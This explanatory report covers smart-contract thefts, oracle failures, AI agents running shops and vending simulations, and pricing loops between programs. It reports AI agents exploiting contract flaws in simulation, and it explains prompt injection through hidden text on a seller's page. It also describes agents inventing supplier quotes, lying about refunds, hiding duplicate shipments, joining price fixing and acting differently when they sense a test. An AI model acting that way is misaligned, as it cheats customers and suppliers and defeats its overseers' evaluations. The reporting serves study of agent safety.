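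Many of these mistakes look trivial in hindsight. SafeMoon, a token project, had a function that destroyed tokens without checking whose they were. In March 2023 an attacker used it to make $8.6 million. In November 2025 another attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies, because its code rounded some numbers in the wrong direction. After The DAO, Buterin had advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract until they had more experience and better tools.

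The median theft in the collection was $49,000, while the average was $2.1 million, so a small number of very large thefts make up most of the $1.1 billion total. The collection covers only contracts that were robbed, so it can't show how many contracts are flawed. Only 153 of the 541 contracts let an owner replace the code. For the others, finding the flaw in time would not have been enough to fix it. Developers can build in a way to pause or upgrade a contract, but users must then trust whoever controls that feature.

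### AI agents as thieves and auditors

Finding these flaws used to take a skilled person, but AI agents can now do some of the work cheaply. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), in a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The agents produced working attacks on 207 of them, using simulated copies of blockchains so that no real money moved. Since a model may have read about older thefts during training, the team looked separately at 34 thefts that took place after the models' training data ended. The agents succeeded in 19 of these and took up to $4.6 million in simulated money, though two contracts accounted for 92% of it.

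The team also ran two models over 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. For one of the models, the search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. One flaw was in a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. The developer had forgotten to make it read-only, so every estimate credited the caller with extra tokens. Four days after the agents found the other flaw, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000. A net profit of about $200 is too small to attract many thieves, but searching was already cheap enough to include contracts that nobody would have paid a human expert to attack.

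Later tests compared attack with defence. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented 117 serious flaws, most of which human auditors had found in public competitions. OpenAI's best agent scored 71.0% at carrying out attacks, up from 33.3% for a model released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding flaws and at fixing them, and some stopped looking after finding one.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, doubted that such scores would carry over to real contracts, because the models might have seen many of the flaws in training. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the agents completed a profitable attack in 110 attempts. OpenZeppelin (2026) also reviewed the EVMBench data and found at least four flaws labelled high severity that nobody could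 exploit in practice.

The agents received very different amounts of help in the two tests, which may explain the gap between zero out of 110 and 19 out of 34. Xiao and colleagues gave them the source code, token balances, a large sum of simulated currency and up to eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made the agents fetch the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. Hints seem to matter a great deal. In one EVMbench experiment, context from a human raised an agent's attack score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

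A June 2026 test by Huang and colleagues covers all three tasks, using real thefts. Their best agent scored 37.5% at finding the flaw and 43.7% at exploiting it when told which function was at fault. The same agent scored 23.4% at repair, which required a fix that blocked the original attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions through. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of the repair cases but kept the contract usable in 1.1%, because its typical patch also blocked legitimate users.

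Newer models have surpassed those used in all of these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. Even with better models, a thief will need only one flaw in any of thousands of contracts and can see from the balance whether an attack worked, while an auditor will have to find every serious flaw in a particular contract with no signal that the job is complete. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter, because they reliably catch familiar mistakes, and having human auditors discard false alarms and handle whatever is specific to the project. Developers have one advantage, since they can scan a contract before anyone puts money in it, but this doesn't protect old contracts that already hold money and cannot be changed.

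### A permanent record of a wrong price

Correct code still pays the wrong person if its data is wrong. A blockchain protects a number from alteration once it is recorded, but it does not check whether the number is accurate. If an oracle reports a price of $1 for a token worth $2,200, thousands of computers will permanently record the price as $1.

The best-documented oracle failures by far involve prices. In June 2019 a data source for Synthetix, a service whose tokens track the prices of currencies and other assets, began to report the Korean won at about 1,000 times its real value. Synthetix drew on more than one source, but further errors in its system let the false price through. A trading bot that was already buying and selling the won token made a paper profit of more than $1 billion within hours. The eventual loss was small only because the bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades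 in return for a reward. The contract would have let the owner keep whatever could be sold.

Lending contracts are especially sensitive to prices. A borrower might deposit ether worth $150 and borrow $100 in another token. If the value of the collateral falls too close to that of the debt, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral of equal value, plus a bonus. This process, called liquidation, protects the lenders when prices fall quickly, and bots compete to carry it out within seconds.

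In November 2020 this rule misfired at Compound, one of the largest lending services. Many of its users had borrowed Dai, a dollar stablecoin. Compound took its Dai price from a single exchange, Coinbase Pro, where Dai briefly jumped to around $1.30. A borrower who owed 100 Dai now appeared to owe $130, and the contracts opened about $89 million of collateral to liquidation. Because liquidation also cancels debt, the borrowers did not lose that whole amount, but they paid the bonuses and lost assets they had meant to keep. The oracle had correctly reported the price on Coinbase Pro, but Dai was trading much closer to a dollar on other markets.

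Moonwell, another lending service, made a simpler mistake in February 2026. One of the tokens it accepts as collateral is cbETH, which represents ether that Coinbase holds for its customers and is worth slightly more than one ether. To price it in dollars, a program has to multiply two numbers:

price of cbETH in dollars = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that a new configuration left out the multiplication needed to calculate the price of cbETH, so the contracts priced it at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. According to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026), liquidation bots seized 1,096 cbETH, which was worth about $2.4 million but corresponded to only around $1,200 of debt at the false price. Moonwell was left with nearly $1.8 million in bad debt, loans that the remaining collateral no longer covered.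 CoinDesk also reports that the correction had to wait for a vote and a five-day delay, rules that normally protect users from sudden changes but here kept a known error in place.

The borrowers had a separate loss of about $2.68 million, spread across about 181 people, according to a recovery plan described by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Moonwell proposed to repay $310,000 immediately and the rest over twelve months from future income.

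The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the faulty code. The model is not solely to blame. Moonwell's token holders voted for the change, and Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that a different pricing error had cost the service almost $3.7 million in November 2025. A check that rejected any price far below the previous one would have caught the $1.12 price.

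Such a check is less useful against small errors. In March 2026 Aave, also a lending service, priced a token called wstETH about 2.85% below its actual exchange rate. Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, explains that many borrowers had borrowed close to the limit, so even this gap made their collateral look insufficient. Cryptocurrency prices often move by 3% in a day, so an oracle that rejected every such change would soon report stale prices.

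### A sensor in a refrigerated container

Unlike a price feed, which can be compared with other markets, a sensor in a container may be the only source of information about what happened there. For example, a smart contract might pay a carrier to transport chilled fish and deduct a penalty if the sensor reports that the fish got too warm.

The sensor may be faulty, for example because its probe has drifted out of calibration. A driver could pack ice around it while the fish warm up, or a buyer who wants a discount could take it out into the sun on arrival. An attacker could also compromise the device, or the computer that forwards its readings, and send invented temperatures. The sensor can sign each reading with a secret key, much as a wallet signs a payment, but the signature proves only that the reading came from a device with that key, and it would still be valid if the sensor were on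 the dashboard instead of with the fish.

Even an honest sensor that works well can produce mostly wrong penalties. Take 10,000 shipments, with error rates invented for the example. Suppose 1% of the shipments spoil. The sensor catches 95% of these and gives a false alarm on 2% of the rest:

- 100 shipments spoil, and the sensor catches 100 × 0.95 = 95 of them.
- 9,900 shipments arrive in good condition, and the sensor gives a false alarm on 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 of them.

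The contract imposes 95 + 198 = 293 penalties, and 198 of these, about two in three, fall on a carrier who delivered good fish, even though the sensor classifies about 98% of all shipments correctly. This happens because good shipments outnumber spoiled ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on good shipments produces more false alarms than there are spoiled shipments. If 10% of shipments spoiled, the same sensor would trigger 950 correct penalties and 180 wrong ones. A penalty is therefore more likely to be wrong for a careful carrier, whose cargo rarely spoils, than for a careless carrier.

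If a person received these alarms, they could open a box of fish before deducting anything. An unsupervised contract has to get better data instead, and an obvious way is to fit three sensors and impose a penalty only if at least two of them raise the alarm. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of a false majority on a good shipment is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The first part covers the three ways in which exactly two sensors can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are wrong. Over 9,900 good shipments, this gives about 12 wrong penalties instead of 198. The vote also catches about 99 of the 100 spoiled shipments, up from 95. Adding two sensors therefore reduces the share of penalties that are wrong from two in three to about one in nine.

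Everything here depends on the word "independently". Three sensors from the same batch may share a calibration error. If they hang side by side near the door, the same gust of warm air reaches all of them whenever a driver opens it. They may also send their readings through one computer, so that an attacker who controls it controls the vote. The next table keeps each sensor's false alarm rate at 2% but varies how many of the false alarms come from a cause that affects all three at once:

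| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Wrong penalties per 10,000 shipments |
|---|---|
| None | About 12 |
| One in ten | About 29 |
| Half | About 102 |
| All | 198 |

If even one false alarm in ten has a cause that the sensors share, the number of wrong penalties more than doubles. If every fault is shared, the second and third sensors add nothing. To benefit from the extra sensors, the parties would need them to come from different makers, sit in different parts of the container and use separate connections, and preferably not all be under the control of the carrier or the buyer. Price oracles have the same problem. Ten servers that all read the Dai price from one exchange would all have reported $1.30.

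### Words that code cannot settle

The freight contract also has a problem that better sensors would not solve. The buyer wants fish that is fit to sell, but the sensor measures temperature, so somebody has to choose a rule that connects the two, such as a penalty if the reading stays above 4°C for more than 30 minutes. Fish may be unharmed after 35 minutes at 4.5°C, or spoil at a lower temperature because it was already old when the carrier collected it. In both cases the contract would apply the rule correctly and reach the wrong result.

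Ordinary contracts often avoid this by using deliberately vague words instead of numbers, because the parties cannot list everything that might happen. They require a carrier to take "reasonable" care, a seller to deliver goods of "satisfactory" quality, or both sides to act in "good faith". Suppose a flood closes the road and the truck waits nine hours, until its cooling unit runs out of fuel. Whether the driver took reasonable care may depend on the weather forecast, how much fuel the truck carried, whether there was another route, and what other drivers did that day. A programmer could add an exception for floods, but would have to define a flood, and the exception would not cover a delay caused by a strike.

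In such a contract, code can still hold the money, record the temperatures and pay at once if nobody objects within two days. The question of reasonable care can go to a person both sides have agreed on, as in the website contract that Buterin sketched in 2014, or the parties could ask an AI model to read the evidence and decide. Either way, the result depends on a judgement, and the parties give up some of the certainty they wanted from a smart contract. If they leave the judge out, their agreement is still vague, and the rule in the code settles the question in advance in favour of whoever benefits from that rule.

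Some people would accept this, because human judgement also gives a dishonest party room to avoid paying. A large buyer can receive good fish, complain about its quality and hold back the money for three months. The supplier may not sue, because a lawyer would cost more than the invoice. A contract that holds the money from the start and releases it on delivery prevents this. Szabo's original proposals had much the same aim.

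International trade already uses a form of strict execution. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once it receives documents that match the agreed list, such as proof of shipment and an insurance certificate. It pays even if the buyer complains about the goods, with a narrow exception for fraud. Exporters value this because they can ship to foreign buyers they don't know without relying on those buyers' willingness to pay. But bank staff examine the documents and can ask about a discrepancy before paying.

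The case for strict execution depends a lot on how often each system gets the answer wrong. Suppose that without automation the carriers in the freight example refused in bad faith to pay 40 of the 100 valid claims for spoiled fish, and paid no invalid ones. A contract with a single sensor would leave only 5 valid claims unpaid but impose 198 wrong penalties, for a total of 203 mistakes instead of 40. With three independent sensors, it would miss about one valid claim and impose 12 wrong penalties, for a total of about 13 mistakes.

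The mistakes that remain fall on different people. A buyer has to recover the money when a carrier refuses a valid claim. If a contract deducts a penalty by mistake and the payment is final, the carrier has to recover it, and any legal remedy comes only after the money has gone. This change helps a small fish shop that deals with a big shipping company, but it hurts an owner-driver with one truck who works for a supermarket and loses money because of a faulty sensor.

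## How do AI agents behave when left to buy, sell and price?

Unlike a smart contract, an AI agent can recognize an odd request and may ask about it. It may also lose track of what it has ordered, act on a false story, or invent one to get a better price. Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has put AI models in charge of real and simulated small businesses since 2025. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, the company mainly tests new models for the leading AI companies before their release. Publicity helps such a company, so its stranger stories deserve some caution, but it also publishes many of the agents' messages, which readers can judge for themselves.

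### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, change prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs stocked the fridge and also played the wholesalers, though Claudius did not know that.

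Claudius found suppliers of unusual products quickly and refused orders for harmful ones, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

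Around 1 April, the Claude agent claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain this, but it blamed most of the commercial mistakes on missing tools and on Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made the agent too willing to agree to requests.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer trial with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius now had proper records of customers and stock, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up a product's price and delivery time before quoting either, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

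Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency roughly eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

It's hard to tell which change improved the results, because the new models, tools and procedures overlapped. The customers had changed too, since many employees had grown tired of haggling. Anthropic still withheld a payment tool, so that Claudius always had to check with a human before buying. The trial therefore shows how an agent chooses stock and sets prices, but it is not a case of unsupervised execution.

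### A shop, a café and fifteen websites

Later trials gave agents more freedom. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna and staffed by humans. That August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal.

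The shop is doing badly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats a local news site's September report that it had no customers and was losing money fast. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also mentions losses but describes the staff as contented. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If that is right, the losses are weak evidence of what an agent could earn in a shop opened to make money.

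The Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, according to Associated Press figures cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Andon Labs hoped that one-off setup costs explained most of the gap.

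Six months later the café was still not making a profit. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's takings. The May figures work out at around $200 in sales a day. Unless the average purchase was now more than $20, sales had fallen a long way since the opening weeks, when curiosity probably brought people in.

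The trial with the least human help, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, ended in December 2026. It had AI models think up their own businesses and run them with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business, and the rules allowed no help from people (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen lost money. A business offering same-day printing of funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and one called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177.

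GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked higher. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the test provides very little evidence about whether these businesses could have worked. It does show that current agents can open a business, advertise it and spend its money without anyone approving the steps.

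### One simulated year

Researchers can run the same simulated business many times without losing real money to an agent's mistakes. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in an imaginary San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather. The model must pay $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row.

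Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs, and excludes unsold stock.

Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a mean of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, up from Gemini 3's earlier record of $5,478. Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July with $11,182, only $245 more than Claude Opus 4.7. The leaderboard lists an uncertainty of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's score, so the two models were effectively level. The improvement was clearer by September, when GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 and the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol $14,428.

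Some press reports attributed Opus 5's $11,182 to the wrong test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says it came from competitive operation, but Opus 5 earned it alone. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run machines at the same location and can agree on prices, it finished with about $7,000. TechFeed correctly reports the two results separately.

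Even the best scores are well below what a strong human strategy is estimated to earn. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that such a strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than taking it from a human player's score.

The simulation also leaves out the difficulty of attracting customers, which seems to trouble the real businesses most. Simulated customers walk past the machine every day and buy if the price is right, while Luna and Mona have to draw in people who could go elsewhere. A model can therefore do well on Vending-Bench 2 by buying cheaply and keeping the machine full. The score also excludes the cost of running the model. A simulated year with Astra costs $810 in fees, which is small next to a balance of $15,515 but would be a heavy expense for a café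 with ten customers a day.

### Forgotten orders and a very large gift

The agents in these trials failed in three ways, which need different remedies: they made mistakes, other people manipulated them, and they behaved improperly to achieve their goals.

Most of Mona's shopping has gone wrong. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes for a menu that doesn't use them. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and warned a barista about an event for 150 guests that did not exist. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

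Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. As new messages arrive, old ones drop out, and the agent can lose the record that it has already bought gloves. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 earned more when set to reason less. At the highest setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning, so its context window filled sooner and the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs offers lost memory only as a hypothesis for why more reasoning led to lower earnings.

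An ordinary stock program does not make this mistake, so the obvious remedy is to have one do the counting and let the agent read the result. Anthropic similarly made the cost of each item permanently visible to Claudius. Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted by InternetUA, thinks Mona isn't stupid, but that its owners told it to run a café without giving it a proper framework to work in.

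Agents also make errors because of gaps in their knowledge. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius and Cash were both ready to agree to 65 cents a pound until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A rule that sends any new type of contract to a person would have caught this error, but a record of past orders would not have.

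An error can be much more expensive when an agent controls a wallet. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which posted on the social network X and held assets on the Solana blockchain, received a stranger's request for about $300 to treat a sick uncle. It sent him some 52 million of its own LOBSTAR tokens, roughly 5% of the total supply. Press accounts valued the gift at $250,000 to more than $440,000. The higher figures would be right only if all the tokens could have been sold at the market price at the time, and the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000. According to the agent's developer, Nik Pash, a crash had wiped its working memory, and after the restart it had lost track of the tokens it already held.

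The uncle may well have been invented, but Lobstar Wilde was willing to give away $300, and its mistake was sending the wrong amount. The transfer could not be reversed, whereas a shop with surplus tomatoes can throw them away and keep trading.

### Persuasion and planted instructions

Anthropic's employees discovered early that they could talk Claudius into things. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new manager. Claudius accepted this, confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

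Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further when Anthropic gave them a machine for their newsroom. One produced a fake document to show that the business was a company with a duty to bring fun and joy to the newspaper's staff. She added forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. The reporters got Claudius to give away its entire stock. The agent had started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

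The reporters set out to break the shop, so its collapse doesn't show how ordinary customers would behave. But a business on the open internet will also meet people who try to break it, and they will have more to gain than the reporters did. Suppliers can manipulate an agent too. In the simulation, Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership".

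The forged minutes were false evidence, which can fool a person too. Prompt injection exploits a weakness more particular to AI models. An attacker plants text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose an office sends an agent to buy printer paper. When the agent opens a seller's page, the model receives the office's instructions and the seller's text as one stream of words. If the page contains a sentence, perhaps in white text on a white background, stating that the buyer has approved the most expensive brand, the model may act as if the office had written it. A human shopper would at least question why the office's approval appeared on a seller's page.

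Newer models resist planted commands better. Boris Cherny called Opus 5 Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in July, though Cherny works for Anthropic, which sells the model. Resistance to planted commands also does not protect an agent from a plausible lie told openly, such as a supplier's false claim that prices are about to double.

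People often cite the theft from AIXBT, an agent with its own wallet that commented on cryptocurrencies on X, as an example of prompt injection. In March 2025 the agent sent 55.5 ether, reportedly worth about $106,000, to a stranger. Its maintainer said an intruder had got into the dashboard used to control the agent and queued two replies that triggered the transfer. If so, the instructions came through the owner's own channel, so even a model that ignored every command from strangers would have sent the money, and securing the dashboard would have helped more than improving the model.

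The general remedy for manipulation is to stop treating text as proof of authority. No sentence on a web page or in a PDF should be able to raise a spending limit or replace a manager, however convincing it is. Signed statements, such as the mandates in Google's payment protocol, can prove authority because a seller can't produce the buyer's signature.

### Invented quotes and missing refunds

Some agents in the simulation manipulated others. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 bought sodas for $1.35 each and, thirteen steps later, told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. It had asked its real supplier for that price and been refused. The new supplier matched the false quote, which lowered the price of a soda by about a quarter. On another occasion, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented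 the results as its previous distributor's price list. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

Customers also lost out. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, lied about paying refunds. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and when a supplier accidentally sent a shipment twice, the model wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this.

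Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test probably misses some lies, since a model may not write down every intention.

It would be easy to conclude that dishonesty is the way to win, but the scores don't support that:

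| Model | Mean final balance | Conduct towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
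| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Made a false claim of loyalty to a supplier, lied about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

Astra, the model with the highest score, never lied, so a business that wants an honest purchasing agent doesn't have to accept poor performance. A false quote can still win a better deal in a single negotiation, as it did with the sodas, and nobody knows how much Astra would have earned if it had told a few lies.

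In Opus 4.8, Andon Labs found none of the lies or unpaid refunds seen in its predecessors, though it still sometimes joined in price fixing. It also earned much less than they had, because it fell for frauds, accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 would, and often left its machine nearly empty. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it usually reasoned about the penalty it might receive rather than the harm. An agent that behaves well for that reason might behave differently once it decides that nobody is checking.

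Lying returned with Claude Fable 5, which followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to push it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoided what was easiest to detect rather than what did the most damage.

To prevent this, the owner has to change what the agent aims for or check what it tells people. Better memory would not help, because the agents often already had the true price, and neither would protection against outsiders, because nobody had tricked them. Checking is feasible because both the agent's claims and its purchases are recorded. A simple program could compare every price the agent quotes to a supplier with its invoices and flag mismatches.

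### Would they do the same in a real business?

Human buyers bluff too. A purchasing manager who says "I can't go above two dollars" may be able to pay more, and no supplier would be shocked to learn it. Andon Labs accepts that asking for a very low price is normal negotiation, but objects to making up a price history. Plenty of human buyers do that as well, so the invented quotes are not evidence that agents are worse than people. They are more worrying because of scale. A dishonest human buyer works for one company, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and each would be making false statements to its suppliers without having asked for them. The refunds are harder to excuse as bluffing, because a customer who is owed money isn't negotiating.

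Another objection is that the instructions encourage dishonesty. The model is told that its owner will judge it "solely on your bank account balance", and a person who took that literally might cut corners too. The instructions surely explain part of the behaviour, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 received the same ones and did not lie. A useful experiment would add one sentence asking for honest dealing and count how many of the lies disappear. If most of them did, the problem would be very easy to fix.

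Claudius was also told to make a profit, but its main fault was generosity. This may be because it dealt with real people who chatted and joked with it, while the simulated agents mostly wrote business emails. Another possible reason is that it ran on older models. Andon Labs noticed the worrying trend only from Opus 4.6 onwards, and says earlier models, including the Sonnet 4.5 that ran the office shop, turned down dishonest plans on ethical grounds. Having one of the ruthless models run the same shop would help separate the two explanations, but nobody seems to have tried it.

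The hardest objection to answer is that the models may know they are in a simulation. Some plainly do. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that believes this sees an unpaid refund as a move in a game, so its conduct may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

But awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very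 tentative.

Anthropic's audits suggest a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic did not estimate whether those choices became better or worse. A good result in a simulation may therefore be as unreliable as a bad one. Anthropic had announced Opus 5 as less deceptive than its other recent models, according to TechFeed, days before reports of the model's invented bids appeared.

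In November 2026 Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2, recalled details from the published paper, such as how the simulation calculates demand, and finished twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed only small orders, which earned it no wholesale discount. It also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. This was a fair reading of the simulation, because Andon Labs had designed it to include bankrupt suppliers and angry customers. But real shops have both too, and an agent that mistook a genuine complaint for a test might not take it seriously.

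Tests with real money avoid part of this problem, because the customers are real even if the agent doubts it. So far these tests can't show whether agents are honest, because an online business with two or three sales gives an agent few chances to cheat customers.

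## What happens in a market where the traders are software?

An agent that runs a shop alone can lose money through its own mistakes. In a market where the other buyers and sellers are also programs, they react to one another, and prices can reach levels that nobody chose. The evidence from real markets comes from online bookselling, share trading and petrol stations, and mostly concerns programs that follow fairly simple rules. Nearly everything known about markets full of AI agents comes from simulations.

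### A book about flies for $23 million

In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. The cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, and the next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the page and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by:

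0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

That is a rise of about 27% a day. A book that started at $100 would pass a million dollars in the 39th round:

| Rounds completed | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | About $1,080 |
| 20 | About $11,600 |
| 30 | About $125,000 |
| 38 | About $840,000 |
| 39 | About $1,065,000 |

Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be slightly cheaper than any other new one. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller. It would then buy profnath's copy and send it on, and the extra 27% would cover the cost.

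The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. The next day its price was $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own price to $134.97. If the spiral had started from similar prices and the programs had repriced once a day, it would have lasted about seven weeks before either seller noticed.

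Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall if it is below 1. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, each round would have multiplied the price by about 0.9966, and a $100 book would have cost about $29 after a year of daily rounds. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but neither seller had set one.

The spiral probably cost the sellers little, because a person wouldn't buy a textbook for $23 million. A purchasing program instructed to get a new copy, with no spending limit, might have bought it.

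### Faster than anyone can step in

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a similar loop ran through the US stock market in minutes instead of weeks. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level. Much of that fall took place within a few minutes, and the index recovered most of it within half an hour.

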